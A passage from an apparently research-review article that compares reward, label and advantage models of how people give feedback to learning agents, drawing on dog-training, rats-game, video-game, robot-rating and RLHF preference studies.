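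I wouldn't read much into the extra praise in 3a; the lack of any reduction is a more reliable finding. The extra praise did not recur in 3b, where the same comparison gave p = 0.58, and the dogs' own behavior may have produced it. A model-based dog seeks out the steps that earn the most reward, so it will receive a disproportionate share of generous responses.

Ho's thesis, based on an earlier experiment with non-exploring dogs, had reached a different conclusion. He found that trainers of feedback-maximizing dogs lowered their rewards for the intermediate steps around the time the dog first completed a perfect day. Several also wrote that they had changed their feedback because they realized the dog was after more rewards.

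That analysis included only trainers whose dog had at least one perfect day. Almost all the sign-reading dogs qualified (57 of 59), but only 59 of the 115 maximizers did, including 2 of the 30 optimistic model-free dogs. A dog that maximizes feedback is likely to go into the house once walking the path again no longer brings better feedback. Selecting trainers whose dogs succeeded therefore tends to select those whose praise had dropped, whether they had understood the dog or were getting bored. The written comments show that some people worked out what was happening. The 2019 analysis, which included everyone, shows that they were too few, or adjusted their feedback too little, to affect the average detectably.

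*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), by Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, starts from the premise that people naturally adapt their teaching to changes in a robot's performance. The live experiments suggest that this adaptation is limited. A trainer can praise a routine step less just by noticing that the dog now takes it reliably. But to stop the dog from exploiting praise, the trainer has to work out why it turns around at the door, and most people seem not to have revised their idea of how the dog interpreted a biscuit. Sarin and Cushman argue that teachers choose feedback using a mental model of the learning process. If so, teachers may keep close track of what the learner knows while being wrong about how it learns.

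The advantage model makes feedback depend on the learner's policy and not on its learning algorithm, so the failure to adjust is not in itself evidence against the model. The loops are a bigger problem because, as with the earlier six-step loop, advantages that follow a stable policy should add up to zero or less over each round trip. A model-based dog that kept pacing had usually found a round trip for which its trainer's feedback added up to more than zero.

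## How trainers differ, and how consistent each one is

A 40% average fall in praise could mean that every trainer praises 40% less, or that two in five stopped praising and the rest didn't change. In the second case, most trainers follow a fixed standard, and only a minority behave anything like the advantage model predicts.

MacGlashan and colleagues varied a dog's history but showed each trainer only one version, and responses varied widely within each group, so we can't tell how any individual would have reacted to a different history. However, the average responses of the improving and steady groups differed by 28 points, and no trainer's response could change by more than 100 points, the full length of the slider. If we take the averages at face value, the history must have affected at least 28% of trainers. If it typically moved the affected trainers by 50 points, from mild punishment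 to mild praise, it affected a little over half of all trainers. The averages would also fit if it had moved every trainer by 28 points.

### Who praises and who punishes

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) sorted trainers by how they usually respond to right and wrong actions. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat came from one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Only running toward the rat was correct. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session once the dog seemed to have learned the task or seemed unable to learn it.

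Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, added studies on Mechanical Turk. In three of these, the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The classification depends on whether the trainer responds to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | What silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
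|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | Little | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | The action was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | The action was right | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | Little | 3 | 10 |

These are counts of training sessions, not people. The 2014 paper mislabels the volunteers' session counts as numbers of participants, but the 2015 version corrects this. Only 105 volunteers completed a session.

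Trainers responded to most correct actions in 96% of the volunteer sessions and 97% of those on Mechanical Turk. They differed much more over mistakes, punishing most wrong actions in 44% of the volunteer sessions but 87% of those on Mechanical Turk.

Recruitment probably explains much of that gap. Some of the volunteers came from online communities for dog trainers, many of whom avoid punishment, and in the first volunteer study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The learner's appearance made no significant difference. The share of reward-focused sessions was 24% when the dog yelped after each punishment and 10% to 14% when it was silent, but the published tests did not find this difference significant. If the yelp did have an effect, sympathy would explain it better than a judgment of the dog's policy.

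The high rates of praise may partly reflect which sessions Loftin and colleagues analyzed. On Mechanical Turk, they kept only sessions in which the dog got at least half of its policy right, and a trainer who seldom responds is less likely to teach the dog that much. In the first volunteer study, 55 of the 126 people never completed a session, and some of them may have stopped giving feedback before they quit.

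When trainers did respond, they were consistent. Volunteers gave feedback with the wrong sign about 8.5% of the time, and trainers in the largest Mechanical Turk comparison, between a dog and a robot, did so about 3.4% of the time. Some said they had pressed the wrong button or reacted too late. The label model predicts this consistency, but the task gave trainers little reason to be inconsistent. Every wrong direction was equally wrong, so there was no middling action that they might praise in a dog that was doing badly and punish in one that was doing well.

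### Changes of strategy during a session

Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the two halves separately to see whether trainers changed their approach as the dog learned. In 216 sessions, the trainer responded to most correct actions in the first half. The response rate fell below 50% in the second half of only five of those sessions.

This is a weak test of diminishing returns. A trainer who went from praising every correct action to praising 55% of them would stay in the same class. At one rat every two seconds, most sessions also lasted only a few minutes. Above all, trainers stopped when they thought the dog had learned the task, which is when they would have had reason to praise it less.

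In some sessions, trainers also changed how they used punishment between the first and second halves. Trainers began 129 sessions by ignoring most mistakes, and in 14 of those they punished most mistakes in the second half. They began 98 sessions by punishing most mistakes, and in eight of those they later stopped doing so. Loftin and colleagues suggest that some trainers start punishing to protect a behavior the dog has already learned. The advantage model also predicts harsher treatment of a competent dog's mistakes. But the difference between 14 and eight could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and a dog that has learned its task makes so few mistakes that one or two key presses can change how a session is classified.

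Two trainers' written comments show that the patterns don't always occur together. One followed the diminishing-returns advice, rewarding every correct response at first and then only some, chosen at random, as the dog improved. This trainer ignored mistakes throughout. The other gave more and more reward for each success, up to five key presses, whereas the advantage model predicts less reward as the dog improves. This trainer then began to punish mistakes once the dog had "learned" the right answer, as the model predicts.

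In two of the Mechanical Turk studies, trainers could see the percentage of the dog's policy that was currently correct. They left most correct actions without a response in 6 of 86 sessions, compared with 3 of 230 sessions with the same dog but no display. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but it treats sessions by the same person as independent, and Loftin and colleagues ran the studies separately. The difference is weak evidence that some people praise less when they can see that the dog already knows the task. In the internet Tetris study by Li and colleagues, trainers who saw a chart of the agent's performance also gave less feedback per move.

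### What silence means when praise fades

An algorithm can learn from a trainer's silence if it takes the trainer's strategy into account. In the second volunteer study, where most trainers were reward-focused, one algorithm inferred the trainer's strategy and used it to interpret silence. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for an algorithm that ignored silence.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithms assume that a trainer first judges whether an action is correct, occasionally making a mistake, and then decides whether to respond. They also assume that the probability of responding depends on that judgment but stays the same throughout training, which is false if trainers praise less often as the dog improves.

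Suppose a reward-focused trainer praises 90% of the actions she judges correct, punishes 10% of those she judges wrong, and misjudges 5% of all actions. The probability of silence is then

- after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14
- after a wrong action: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86

Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action, so the dog should treat it as fairly strong evidence of a mistake. Now suppose that the dog becomes reliable and she praises only 40% of the actions she judges correct:

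- after a correct action: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.615
- after a wrong action: 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.885

Silence is now only 1.4 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so it is weak evidence of a mistake. A dog that still assumes a praise rate of 90% will treat it as much stronger evidence than it is. If all four directions seem equally likely at first, one reward makes a direction 19 times as likely to be right as any other. Two silences then make that direction only about half as likely as any other, so the dog tries something else. If the dog assumed the correct praise rate, the original direction would still be about nine times as likely as any other.

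The error also builds up. Nine rewards and one silence for the same correct action would multiply the odds in its favor over any one alternative by about 50 billion. If the dog kept assuming the old praise rate, four rewards and six silences would multiply them by only 2.4, so a satisfied trainer would look almost the same to the dog as one with no opinion.

Silence can even switch from being evidence of a wrong action to being evidence of a correct one. If the trainer also begins to punish 90% of the actions she judges wrong, silence becomes 4.6 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. Loftin and colleagues recognize that some trainers change in this way and suggest extending their model to allow for it.

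Counting silence as zero feedback creates a similar problem, because trainers stay silent for different reasons. Under the advantage model, zero feedback means that an action is about as good as what the agent usually does. But silence may mean that the action was wrong if the trainer is reward-focused, or that no comment is needed if the trainer's praise has faded. Trainers in the dog experiments of MacGlashan and colleagues and Ho and colleagues had to respond after every step, which partly avoids this ambiguity, though they could still choose "do nothing" for any of these reasons.

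### Two standards for a step along the path

The rats game has one correct answer for each rat. On a path, trainers can also disagree about which actions deserve praise. In the isolated-action experiment, where 39 people judged single steps by unfamiliar dogs, Ho and colleagues grouped the people whose feedback was most alike across 22 different steps:

- Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones.
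- Sixteen praised any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden.
- The other eight fell into several smaller groups.

Most of the 16 trainers had understood the task. When they described beforehand what the dog should learn, 11 mentioned getting to the house.

Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for the permissive group. These trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it which way to go, or they may have assumed that a dog thinks in terms of good and bad kinds of tile. If they were teaching in stages, their feedback would depend on the dog's current policy. They would praise a novice's backward step as a suboptimal improvement, then object to the same step later. If they were thinking in terms of tiles, they might go on praising backward steps indefinitely, as the reward model predicts.

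A third possibility is that the permissive trainers imagined a dog that usually tramples the garden, so even a step back along the path was an improvement. The advantage model could produce both large groups if people made different assumptions about dogs they had never seen. Each trainer gave feedback on each step only once, without any history, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

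The clusters are also tentative, because their number depends on how alike people's answers must be to count as one group, and the article doesn't report whether the same groups appeared among the 80 people in the follow-up experiment. Still, an average can hide a difference this large. Blame from one group and praise from the other can add up to near-indifference toward a backward step, even if hardly anyone is indifferent. The difference also helps explain why live dogs could collect rewards by pacing. If the proportions were similar in those experiments, about two in five trainers would have been inclined to praise a dog for walking along the path in either direction.

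People didn't attach the same meaning to the feedback scale either. According to the instructions, one shock and one biscuit should cancel out. When Ho and colleagues asked 39 people what a dog would think of getting both, 16 said it would prefer both, 16 said it would prefer neither, and seven said it wouldn't care. For two scoldings and two words of praise, 25 of the 39 thought the dog would rather have the feedback than nothing. A trainer may therefore see feedback that totals zero on the experimenter's scale as a net reward. This makes it harder to test the advantage model's prediction that praise and blame balance, but it doesn't affect comparisons of one person's responses to the same step over time.

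### Two equally good routes

Trainers can also differ when a task has several perfect solutions. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), asked ten graduate students to give positive or negative critiques of an agent that followed policies fixed in advance in two small grid worlds. In one world, the two best routes to the goal looked identical. In the other, both routes were equally good for an agent that made no mistakes, but one ran beside pits.

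Afterwards, Sahni and colleagues asked the students whether they had preferred either route. Nobody had a preference in the world with identical routes. In the world with pits, six said they preferred the safer route, mostly because the agent was less likely to fall in, and four had no preference. One of the four wanted the agent to know more than one path, and another judged the agent by its first move.

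With ten people, the true share who prefer the safer route could be from about 26% to 88%. The students reported these preferences in an interview, and the paper doesn't compare them with the feedback the students gave.

The safer route would be a good test of policy-dependence. The route beside the pits is worse for an agent that still makes random moves, because one slip can end in a pit, but the two routes are equal for an agent that never slips. A trainer who follows the advantage model should therefore favor the safer route only until the agent becomes reliable, while a trainer with a fixed dislike of danger would keep favoring it. Sahni and colleagues asked about preferences only once, at the end, so they can't distinguish these two kinds of trainer.

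Sahni and colleagues also considered the opposite of diminishing returns, a strategy in which the teacher is more likely to praise a correct action if the agent has tried it before. A teacher might do this to strengthen one good solution rather than confuse the agent with several. This feedback also depends on the agent's past behavior. They tested the strategy only with simulated teachers, so their results don't show how many people use it.

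### Similar scenes, different scores

A trainer who judges the same behavior differently at different times may be keeping up with the agent's progress or just being inconsistent. Ji and Chen (2025) encountered this problem in *Pref-GUIDE*, which used recordings of 50 people training agents in three video games. Each person gave continuous feedback between −1 and +1 while watching an agent learn for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes each in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek.

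Ji and Chen suspected that people reward an agent for exploring early on but later expect it to head for the goal. Trainers would then praise wandering at first and criticize it later, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with their scripted dog.

To check, Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to measure how similar short clips of play were, and plotted similar clips close together. For most of the 50 people, similarity between clips had no clear relation to the feedback, although this was less obvious in Bowling. For one person, they then picked eight clips from each game and matched each with the most similar clip from at least 100 time steps away. That person had given very different scores to nearly identical scenes.

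They regard this as strong evidence that people's standards shift. It does show that feedback is a poor match for what is on the screen, but at least five things could cause that:

| Cause | How scores for similar scenes would change | What would predict the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on current behavior | Down as the agent improves, up again if it relapses | The agent's skill |
| Drift or tiredness | Gradually, whatever the agent does | Time spent training |
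| Delayed reactions | In either direction | What happened a moment earlier |
| Missing context | In either direction | Facts that the clip doesn't show |
| Noise | In either direction | Nothing |

Missing context is a particular problem in Find Treasure. Walking into a room is useful the first time but wastes time once the agent has searched it. A clip of three images may look the same in both cases, but even a trainer with entirely fixed standards would score the two clips differently.

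Ji and Chen's hypothesis about exploration implies that the later of two similar clips should tend to get the lower score, but their plots don't show whether it did. The plots also don't compare pairs of similar clips from distant moments with equally similar pairs from neighboring moments. If scores differed just as much within the neighboring pairs, noise would be a better explanation than shifting standards.

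Ji and Chen compared clips only within windows of ten consecutive clips, or about five seconds, rather than using each score directly, and they treated small differences as ties. They used the resulting preferences to train a model that continued teaching the agent after the person had left. The agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the windows and compared clips from the whole session. A short window doesn't protect against noise that is independent from one clip to the next, so this result indirectly suggests that part of the inconsistency builds up slowly.

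That supports the idea that the trainer's standard shifts, but doesn't show that it shifts with the agent's policy. The agent's skill, the trainer's tiredness and the trainer's sense of what +0.5 means all hardly change over five seconds, so the windows would help whichever of them caused the shift.

In a second method, Ji and Chen trained a separate model on each person's feedback and had the 50 models vote on which of two clips was better. This produced the best agents in all three games. Because voting averages out individual differences, it can't show whether some trainers adjust to the agent while others keep a fixed standard.

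The recordings might still answer that question. The agents presumably learned at different speeds, so after six minutes some would have been much better than others. If people raise their standards as the agent improves, those with better agents should by then be giving lower scores for similar scenes, but if standards drift with time, the agent's skill should make no difference. An analyst would also have to compare each person's scores with their own earlier ones, because a trainer who was strict from the start may have produced a better agent. Ji and Chen used the recordings to improve how agents learn and did not make this comparison.

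### Ratings without a learner

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate recorded clips of simulated robots instead of a live learner. Seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. They could replay clips, skip difficult ones and choose how many rating levels to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores under the task's own reward function.

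This may not be inconsistency. The instructions for the robot arm were to prefer slow, controlled movement and to value staying near the target. Two clips can earn the same total score while one looks smoother, and a person who always rates the smoother clip higher is consistent. Measuring consistency would require showing people the same clip twice, and the paper reports no such repeats.

Kharyal and colleagues handled differences between people by training a separate reward model for each person and using only the order of that person's ratings, so one person's 3 didn't have to mean the same as another's. The robots learned almost as well from these ratings as from simulated ratings based on the true score, so the ratings must have contained a good deal of reliable information. But the method can work despite a lot of random error, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

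The clips came from a fixed collection, recorded while an agent was learning. No agent improved or got worse in response to the ratings, so they can't show whether trainers adjust to a learner's current policy. The researchers have released the ratings, so if the order of the clips is known, others could check whether people rate a middling clip higher after a bad one. Ramesh and colleagues found such a contrast effect with Atari games. Finding it in these ratings would show that it can occur without any teaching.

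Drift would be harder to detect because people could extend their scale. Someone who had already used the lowest rating could give a worse clip −1, so they would have less need to change what the old ratings mean. A slider with fixed ends doesn't allow this.

### How common each pattern is

Ho's thesis still has the best individual figures for fading praise. In it, 17 of 41 trainers cut back significantly, and three of them stopped completely. In the rats game, the response rate for correct actions dropped below half in only 5 of 216 sessions. These results are compatible because Ho measured the total strength of feedback to a dog that kept performing perfectly, while Loftin and colleagues measured how often people responded before they declared the training finished. Together, the results suggest that many people praise a competent learner less, but few stop praising it.

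Both shares probably depend on who takes part. Experience training dogs made a difference in Ho's data and in the first rats study, so dog owners could produce quite different shares from students.

The only figure we have for praise of suboptimal improvement is the lower limit of 28% from the scripted dog. It ignores sampling error and doesn't distinguish the advantage model from a contrast effect. The closest we have to a count for harsher punishment after mastery is the 14 sessions in which trainers switched to punishing most mistakes, but trainers in eight other sessions changed in the opposite direction. None of these studies gives the share of trainers whose feedback grows in proportion to the size of an improvement.

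It is also unclear whether these are stable habits. A trainer who stops praising a dog on a path might keep praising an agent in a treasure hunt, where success is less routine. The volunteers in the rats game often trained more than one dog, but Loftin and colleagues don't report how many kept the same strategy from one dog to the next. The recordings Ji and Chen used cover three games, so they could show whether the same people adjust their standards in each.

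## How well each model fits the recorded feedback

Most of the published results are averages over trainers. These averages can't show how many people follow each model, but they can be used to apply the same tests to all three models.

### The models as equations

Let F be the feedback a trainer gives to action a in situation s. Each model predicts the average of F, and an error term, ε, covers everything else, such as slips, moods and careless use of the slider.

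- Reward model: F = R(s,a) + ε
- Label model: F = c × L(s,a) + ε, where L is +1 for the right action and −1 for any other
- Advantage model: F = k × [Q(s,a) − V̂(s)] + ε

The constants c and k convert a judgment into slider units. The hat on V̂ marks an estimate based on the probabilities that the trainer has inferred: V̂(s) = Σ π̂(s,a) Q(s,a). Shah and colleagues need neither the hat nor the error term, because they analyze an algorithm and have no human data.

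Only the advantage model has a term that depends on the dog's habits. The error must therefore average zero whatever the dog has done before, because otherwise it could explain any result. The error doesn't have to be small or follow a bell curve. Inconsistent scoring like that found by Ji and Chen makes single responses hard to predict, but it doesn't make one group of trainers score more generously than another.

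Under the label model, people can also err by giving feedback with the wrong sign. If a fraction e of responses have the wrong sign, the average response to a wrong action is −c × (1 − 2e), which is negative as long as fewer than half of the responses are mistakes. In the rats game of Loftin and colleagues, the error rate was at most about 8.5%.

### Predictions and outcomes

The first three results below come from MacGlashan and colleagues, with their slider values divided by 50 so that every number runs from −1 to +1. The last two come from the longer scripted experiment by Ho and colleagues.

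| Result | Recorded | Reward model | Label model | Advantage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step by the improving and steady dogs | +0.20 and −0.37 | No difference | No difference | Improving dog gets more |
| Steady dog's usual detour | −0.37 | Same as for the other dogs | Negative | About 0 |
| Degrading dog's detour | −0.22 | Same as for the other dogs | Negative, same as for the steady dog | Negative, harsher than for the steady dog |
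| Praise for correct steps as the dog masters the task | Falls from 0.89 to 0.43 | No change | No change | Falls toward 0 |
| Praise after seven perfect days | 0.43 | Same as at the start | Same as at the start | About 0 |

The reward model explains none of the changes. We can set R to match any single average, such as −0.37 for the detour, but the same value must also apply to the improving dog, whose trainers gave +0.20.

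The label model fits the levels of feedback better. The detour isn't the shortest safe route, so a trainer who considers it wrong will punish it whether the dog is steady or degrading. This is consistent with the lack of a significant difference between those two groups. The model also explains why praise persists, since a correct step remains correct however often the dog repeats it. But it can't account for average praise for a suboptimal step unless most of the improving group made mistakes, and it doesn't explain why praise would halve.

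The advantage model has the opposite strengths. It correctly predicts that the improving dog will get more positive feedback than the steady one and that praise will fall with mastery. But it also predicts almost no response to the steady dog or to mastered steps, whereas trainers punished the steady dog and praised the mastered steps. Trainers' doubts about whether the dog has learned could explain some of that praise, but they do little to explain the punishment.

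By a rough calculation that assumes equal group sizes, differences between the group averages account for about 22% of the variation in responses in the three-group experiment. The rest is variation among people who saw the same dog, so no model that predicts one number per group can explain more than 22%. A single fixed value or label explains none of the variation. The advantage model explains about 5%, even if we choose the values of the three routes to suit it, because its large error on the steady dog cancels most of its gains in the other groups. If trainers estimate the policy as cautiously as Fido's owner did, the figure rises to 7%.

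### A label plus an advantage

Since the two models fail in different places, an obvious step is to add them together:

F = c × L(s,a) + k × [Q(s,a) − V̂(s)] + ε

In this mixed model, the trainer judges whether the action was right and then adjusts for how it compares with the dog's usual behavior. For the steady dog the adjustment is about zero, so the −0.37 must come from the label, and c is about 0.37. The improving dog's detour gets the same label but also an adjustment of +0.56, so the trainer praises it instead of punishing it.

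The adjustment should be about zero again once a dog has mastered its task, so the remaining praise gives another estimate of c. This estimate was 0.43 for the scripted dog. In the live experiment with dogs that never explored, praise for intermediate steps ended at about 0.37. These estimates are close even though they come from different people and two different maps.

The agreement may be partly luck, because it depends on assuming that trainers were sure by the end that the dog would get it right. If they still thought it had a one-in-three chance of going wrong, like the cautious trainer who had seen three mistakes and then seven successes, advantage would account for most of the leftover 0.43, and c would be only about 0.10.

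The mixed model can't predict milder feedback for the degrading dog than for the steady one. Its best fit predicts −0.29 for both, which explains about 20% of the variation out of a possible 22%. But this is weak support, because the model has three adjustable numbers (the size of the label, the gain from bad to alright and the loss from good to alright) and only three averages to match. It would have fitted perfectly if the improving dog had received the most favorable feedback and the degrading dog the least.

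The compromise also requires trainers to call the detour wrong while seeing it as hardly any worse than the best route. Trainers can consistently do both, since a label marks an error without showing how serious it is. In the simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, the detour also scores only just below the best route.

The six-step loop through the garden is a harder test. Four of its steps are correct, three along the path and one out of the garden, and two are wrong. The labels therefore add up to 2c, and neither this total nor the total of the advantages depends on the dog's past behavior. So the mixed model predicts the same total for a novice and an expert, but the recorded total fell from +1.20 for unfamiliar dogs to +0.19 after seven perfect days.

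Under the advantage model, trainers who praise right steps less also blame wrong steps more. Trainers praised the expert dog less but did not blame it more, which looks more like they were losing interest. The totals come from separate experiments, so this is only moderate evidence against the mixed model. The model also has difficulty with the gap between exploring and non-exploring live dogs, which it can only just fit.

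### Trainers who expect progress

An equation can also express the idea that trainers compare the dog with what it should be able to do by now:

F = k × [Q(s,a) − B(s)] + ε, where B(s) = V̂(s) + g × [V*(s) − V̂(s)]

V* is the value of behaving perfectly from that point on, and g is the share of the gap between current and perfect behavior that the trainer expects the dog to have closed. The model reduces to the ordinary advantage model when g = 0, while at g = 1 the trainer compares every action with perfect behavior and so never praises anything.

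In the earlier garden example, g was 0.5, so the degrading dog received twice the steady dog's punishment. In general, the steady dog receives g times the degrading dog's punishment, so the two punishments are nearly equal only if g is close to 1. With the garden's values, expectations that high would leave no praise for the improving dog.

The model can still predict praise for the improving dog if the detour is almost as good as the best route. Under the simulation's scoring, a dog that switches from the green tiles to the detour closes about 98% of the gap to the best route. The model comes close to the recorded averages if trainers expect the dog to have closed about 97% of that gap after two episodes. If they expect 90%, the improving dog should get five times as much praise as the degrading dog gets punishment, which is far from what happened. If they expect 99%, the improving dog should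 get no praise. So this model can also explain about 20% of the variation, but only if trainers have a very exact expectation, which nobody measured.

Feedback given after the dog has mastered the task is clearer evidence against expected progress. The model predicts praise of k × (1 − g) × [V*(s) − V̂(s)] for the right action, which shrinks to zero as the dog becomes perfect. This explains why praise declines, but not why 0.43 remains, unless trainers doubted that the dog had mastered the task.

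Feedback in Sarin and Cushman's experiment fits this model in one respect. The learner's fourth choice matched the target on two features, no more than its third, and drew negative feedback on average in all three versions. This is consistent with teachers having expected three matches by then and being disappointed with two.

Sarin and Cushman tested two simpler rules. Under the first, teachers copy the task's points, which were 100 for the target and 1 for every other object. Under the second, teachers give more favorable feedback the more features match. Both rules predict equal feedback for all three versions, so neither can be the whole explanation. The points rule also can't explain why feedback improved when the learner went from no matches to one, since both choices earned 1 point. A strict label model can't explain that improvement either, because both choices were wrong. Expected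 progress explains the differences among the three versions only if teachers keep track of which features the learner seems to know.

| Result | Label plus advantage | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the improving dog | Fits | Fits if expectations aren't too high |
| Punishment of the steady dog | Fits | Fits |
| Milder response to the degrading dog than to the steady one | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
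| Decline of praise with mastery | Fits | Fits |
| Praise that remains after mastery | Fits | Fits only if trainers still have doubts |
| Smaller loop total after a long good record | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

### Fitting individual trainers

Because the models have so many adjustable numbers and there are so few averages to fit, a better test would use each trainer's own responses. The usual method is to compare likelihoods, meaning how probable each model makes the responses that people actually gave. Neither of the main dog-training papers does this. MacGlashan and colleagues compare their groups with rank tests. Ho and colleagues fit straight lines to the decline in praise, with a separate level and slope for each trainer. Their two formal models of learning from feedback describe the learners, and they stress that "these are not computational models of our human participants".

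The longer scripted experiment would suit a likelihood comparison well because its 41 trainers each responded about 50 times to the same steps. An analyst could update each trainer's estimate of the policy after every step, fit the constants to some of the days and predict the responses on the others. Extra constants would then improve a model's predictions only if they captured a real pattern in the feedback. The unreported relapse on day 13 would be the best day to predict, because the models' predictions differ most there.

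Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well the three models fit the recorded feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the August 2026 review, still relies on the 2017 experiment.

The closest later work fits a separate equation to each trainer but leaves out the learner's history. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to each give a robot 34 scores, from 1 to 10, as it played the card game Set. The robot had to pick three cards that were all alike or all different in each of four features (number, shape, color and fill). Its choices were scripted, and participants knew it wouldn't learn during the session.

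Georgiou and colleagues predicted each person's scores from how many of the three cards the robot chose belonged to the solution and how many of the four features satisfied the rules. On average, these two counts explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, with a range of 61% to 98% across people. The number of correct cards alone had a significant effect for nine people, the number of correct features alone for seven, and both for the other 20.

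This average of 84% is the best result for the reward model in any of the experiments, since both properties belong to the action and not to the robot's record. It leaves 16% for history and noise together. But much of the 84% was easy to explain, because the gap between successful choices (average score 9.87) and failures (4.20) alone accounts for more than half of the overall variation in scores. People also had little reason to judge the robot by its progress, because they knew their scores wouldn't change what it did next.

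The robot's choices also tended to improve from one attempt to the next on the same board, so a preference for improvement could look like a preference for better choices. The published regressions have no term for earlier attempts, but the recordings could partly separate the two preferences. On three boards, the robot's second attempt had one correct card and two correct features. On one of these boards, its first attempt had fewer of both, while on the other two it had more of one and fewer of the other. If feedback depends on earlier attempts, the same person should score these second attempts differently.

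### Summed reward against regret

Researchers have compared models by likelihood in a related task, where people choose between two short pieces of behavior instead of praising a single action. Many systems that learn from human preferences assume that people choose the piece, or segment, that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption against a model based on regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behavior. (The first author also ran the Tetris experiments.)

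Suppose a van loses one point for every square it drives. In one segment it drives two squares toward its destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both segments collect −2, so a person who goes by summed reward has no preference. The regret of the first is zero, because the van did the best it could. The regret of the second is 4, because the van wasted two moves and now needs two more to get back. In a task without chance events, the formula is

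regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)].

Both models then turn the difference between two segments' scores into a probability. A segment's score is its summed reward in one model and its negated regret in the other. If the scores are S₁ and S₂, the probability that a person prefers the first segment is 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), which is one half when the scores are equal.

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. Participants first drove the van, with the points presented as dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

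They measured fit by cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded choice. Lower is better:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Typical probability given to the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each score back into a probability. Knox and colleagues fitted one scaling constant per model and tested it on held-out choices, so the regret model's better fit doesn't come from having more adjustable parameters. Its lead over 1,812 choices is substantial, but it predicts a single choice only modestly better than a coin flip. The researchers had designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out, which puts the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes people recognize the best behavior.

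A separate analysis supports the result. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the one in which the van's prospects improved more between start and finish. The rank correlations were at least 0.3.

### Teaching people to follow a model

People's choices also depend on what the experimenter shows and asks them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to see whether they could push people toward one model or the other. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training AI systems on human judgments.) They randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered toward summed reward or a group steered toward regret. The percentages show how many choices agreed with each model, in the control group and then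 in the steered group:

| How the researchers steered people | People per group | Agreement with summed reward | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity beside each segment | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
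| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward summed reward, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already thinking that way. In all four experiments, regret matched more of the control group's choices than summed reward did. People who had learned to follow regret agreed with the rule more than those who had learned to follow summed reward (6.3 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

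Teaching people to calculate regret in one game had no measurable effect on their choices in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out, and those who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. In another experiment with random teleporting tunnels, a question meant to steer people toward a third model significantly moved them toward the regret model instead.

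The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their p-values indicate. The tests treat each choice as independent, but only nine or ten people made the choices in each group, so one or two unusual participants could produce a sizable shift. The effect of displaying the quantities is much more certain, because each group had around 40 people and the changes were 20 points or more.

In any study that fits models to trainers' feedback, the best-fitting model may depend partly on the instructions trainers received. The labels that MacGlashan and colleagues gave their dogs may have encouraged trainers to compare each dog with its past performance, whereas the scale from "very poor" to "excellent" used by Georgiou and colleagues may have encouraged trainers to apply a fixed standard.

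### Regret has a fixed baseline

The success of regret may look like support for the advantage model, especially since *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up to the 2022 study, treats people's choices as evidence of an "optimal advantage function". But that function compares an action with the best possible behavior, whereas the advantage model compares it with what the agent currently does:

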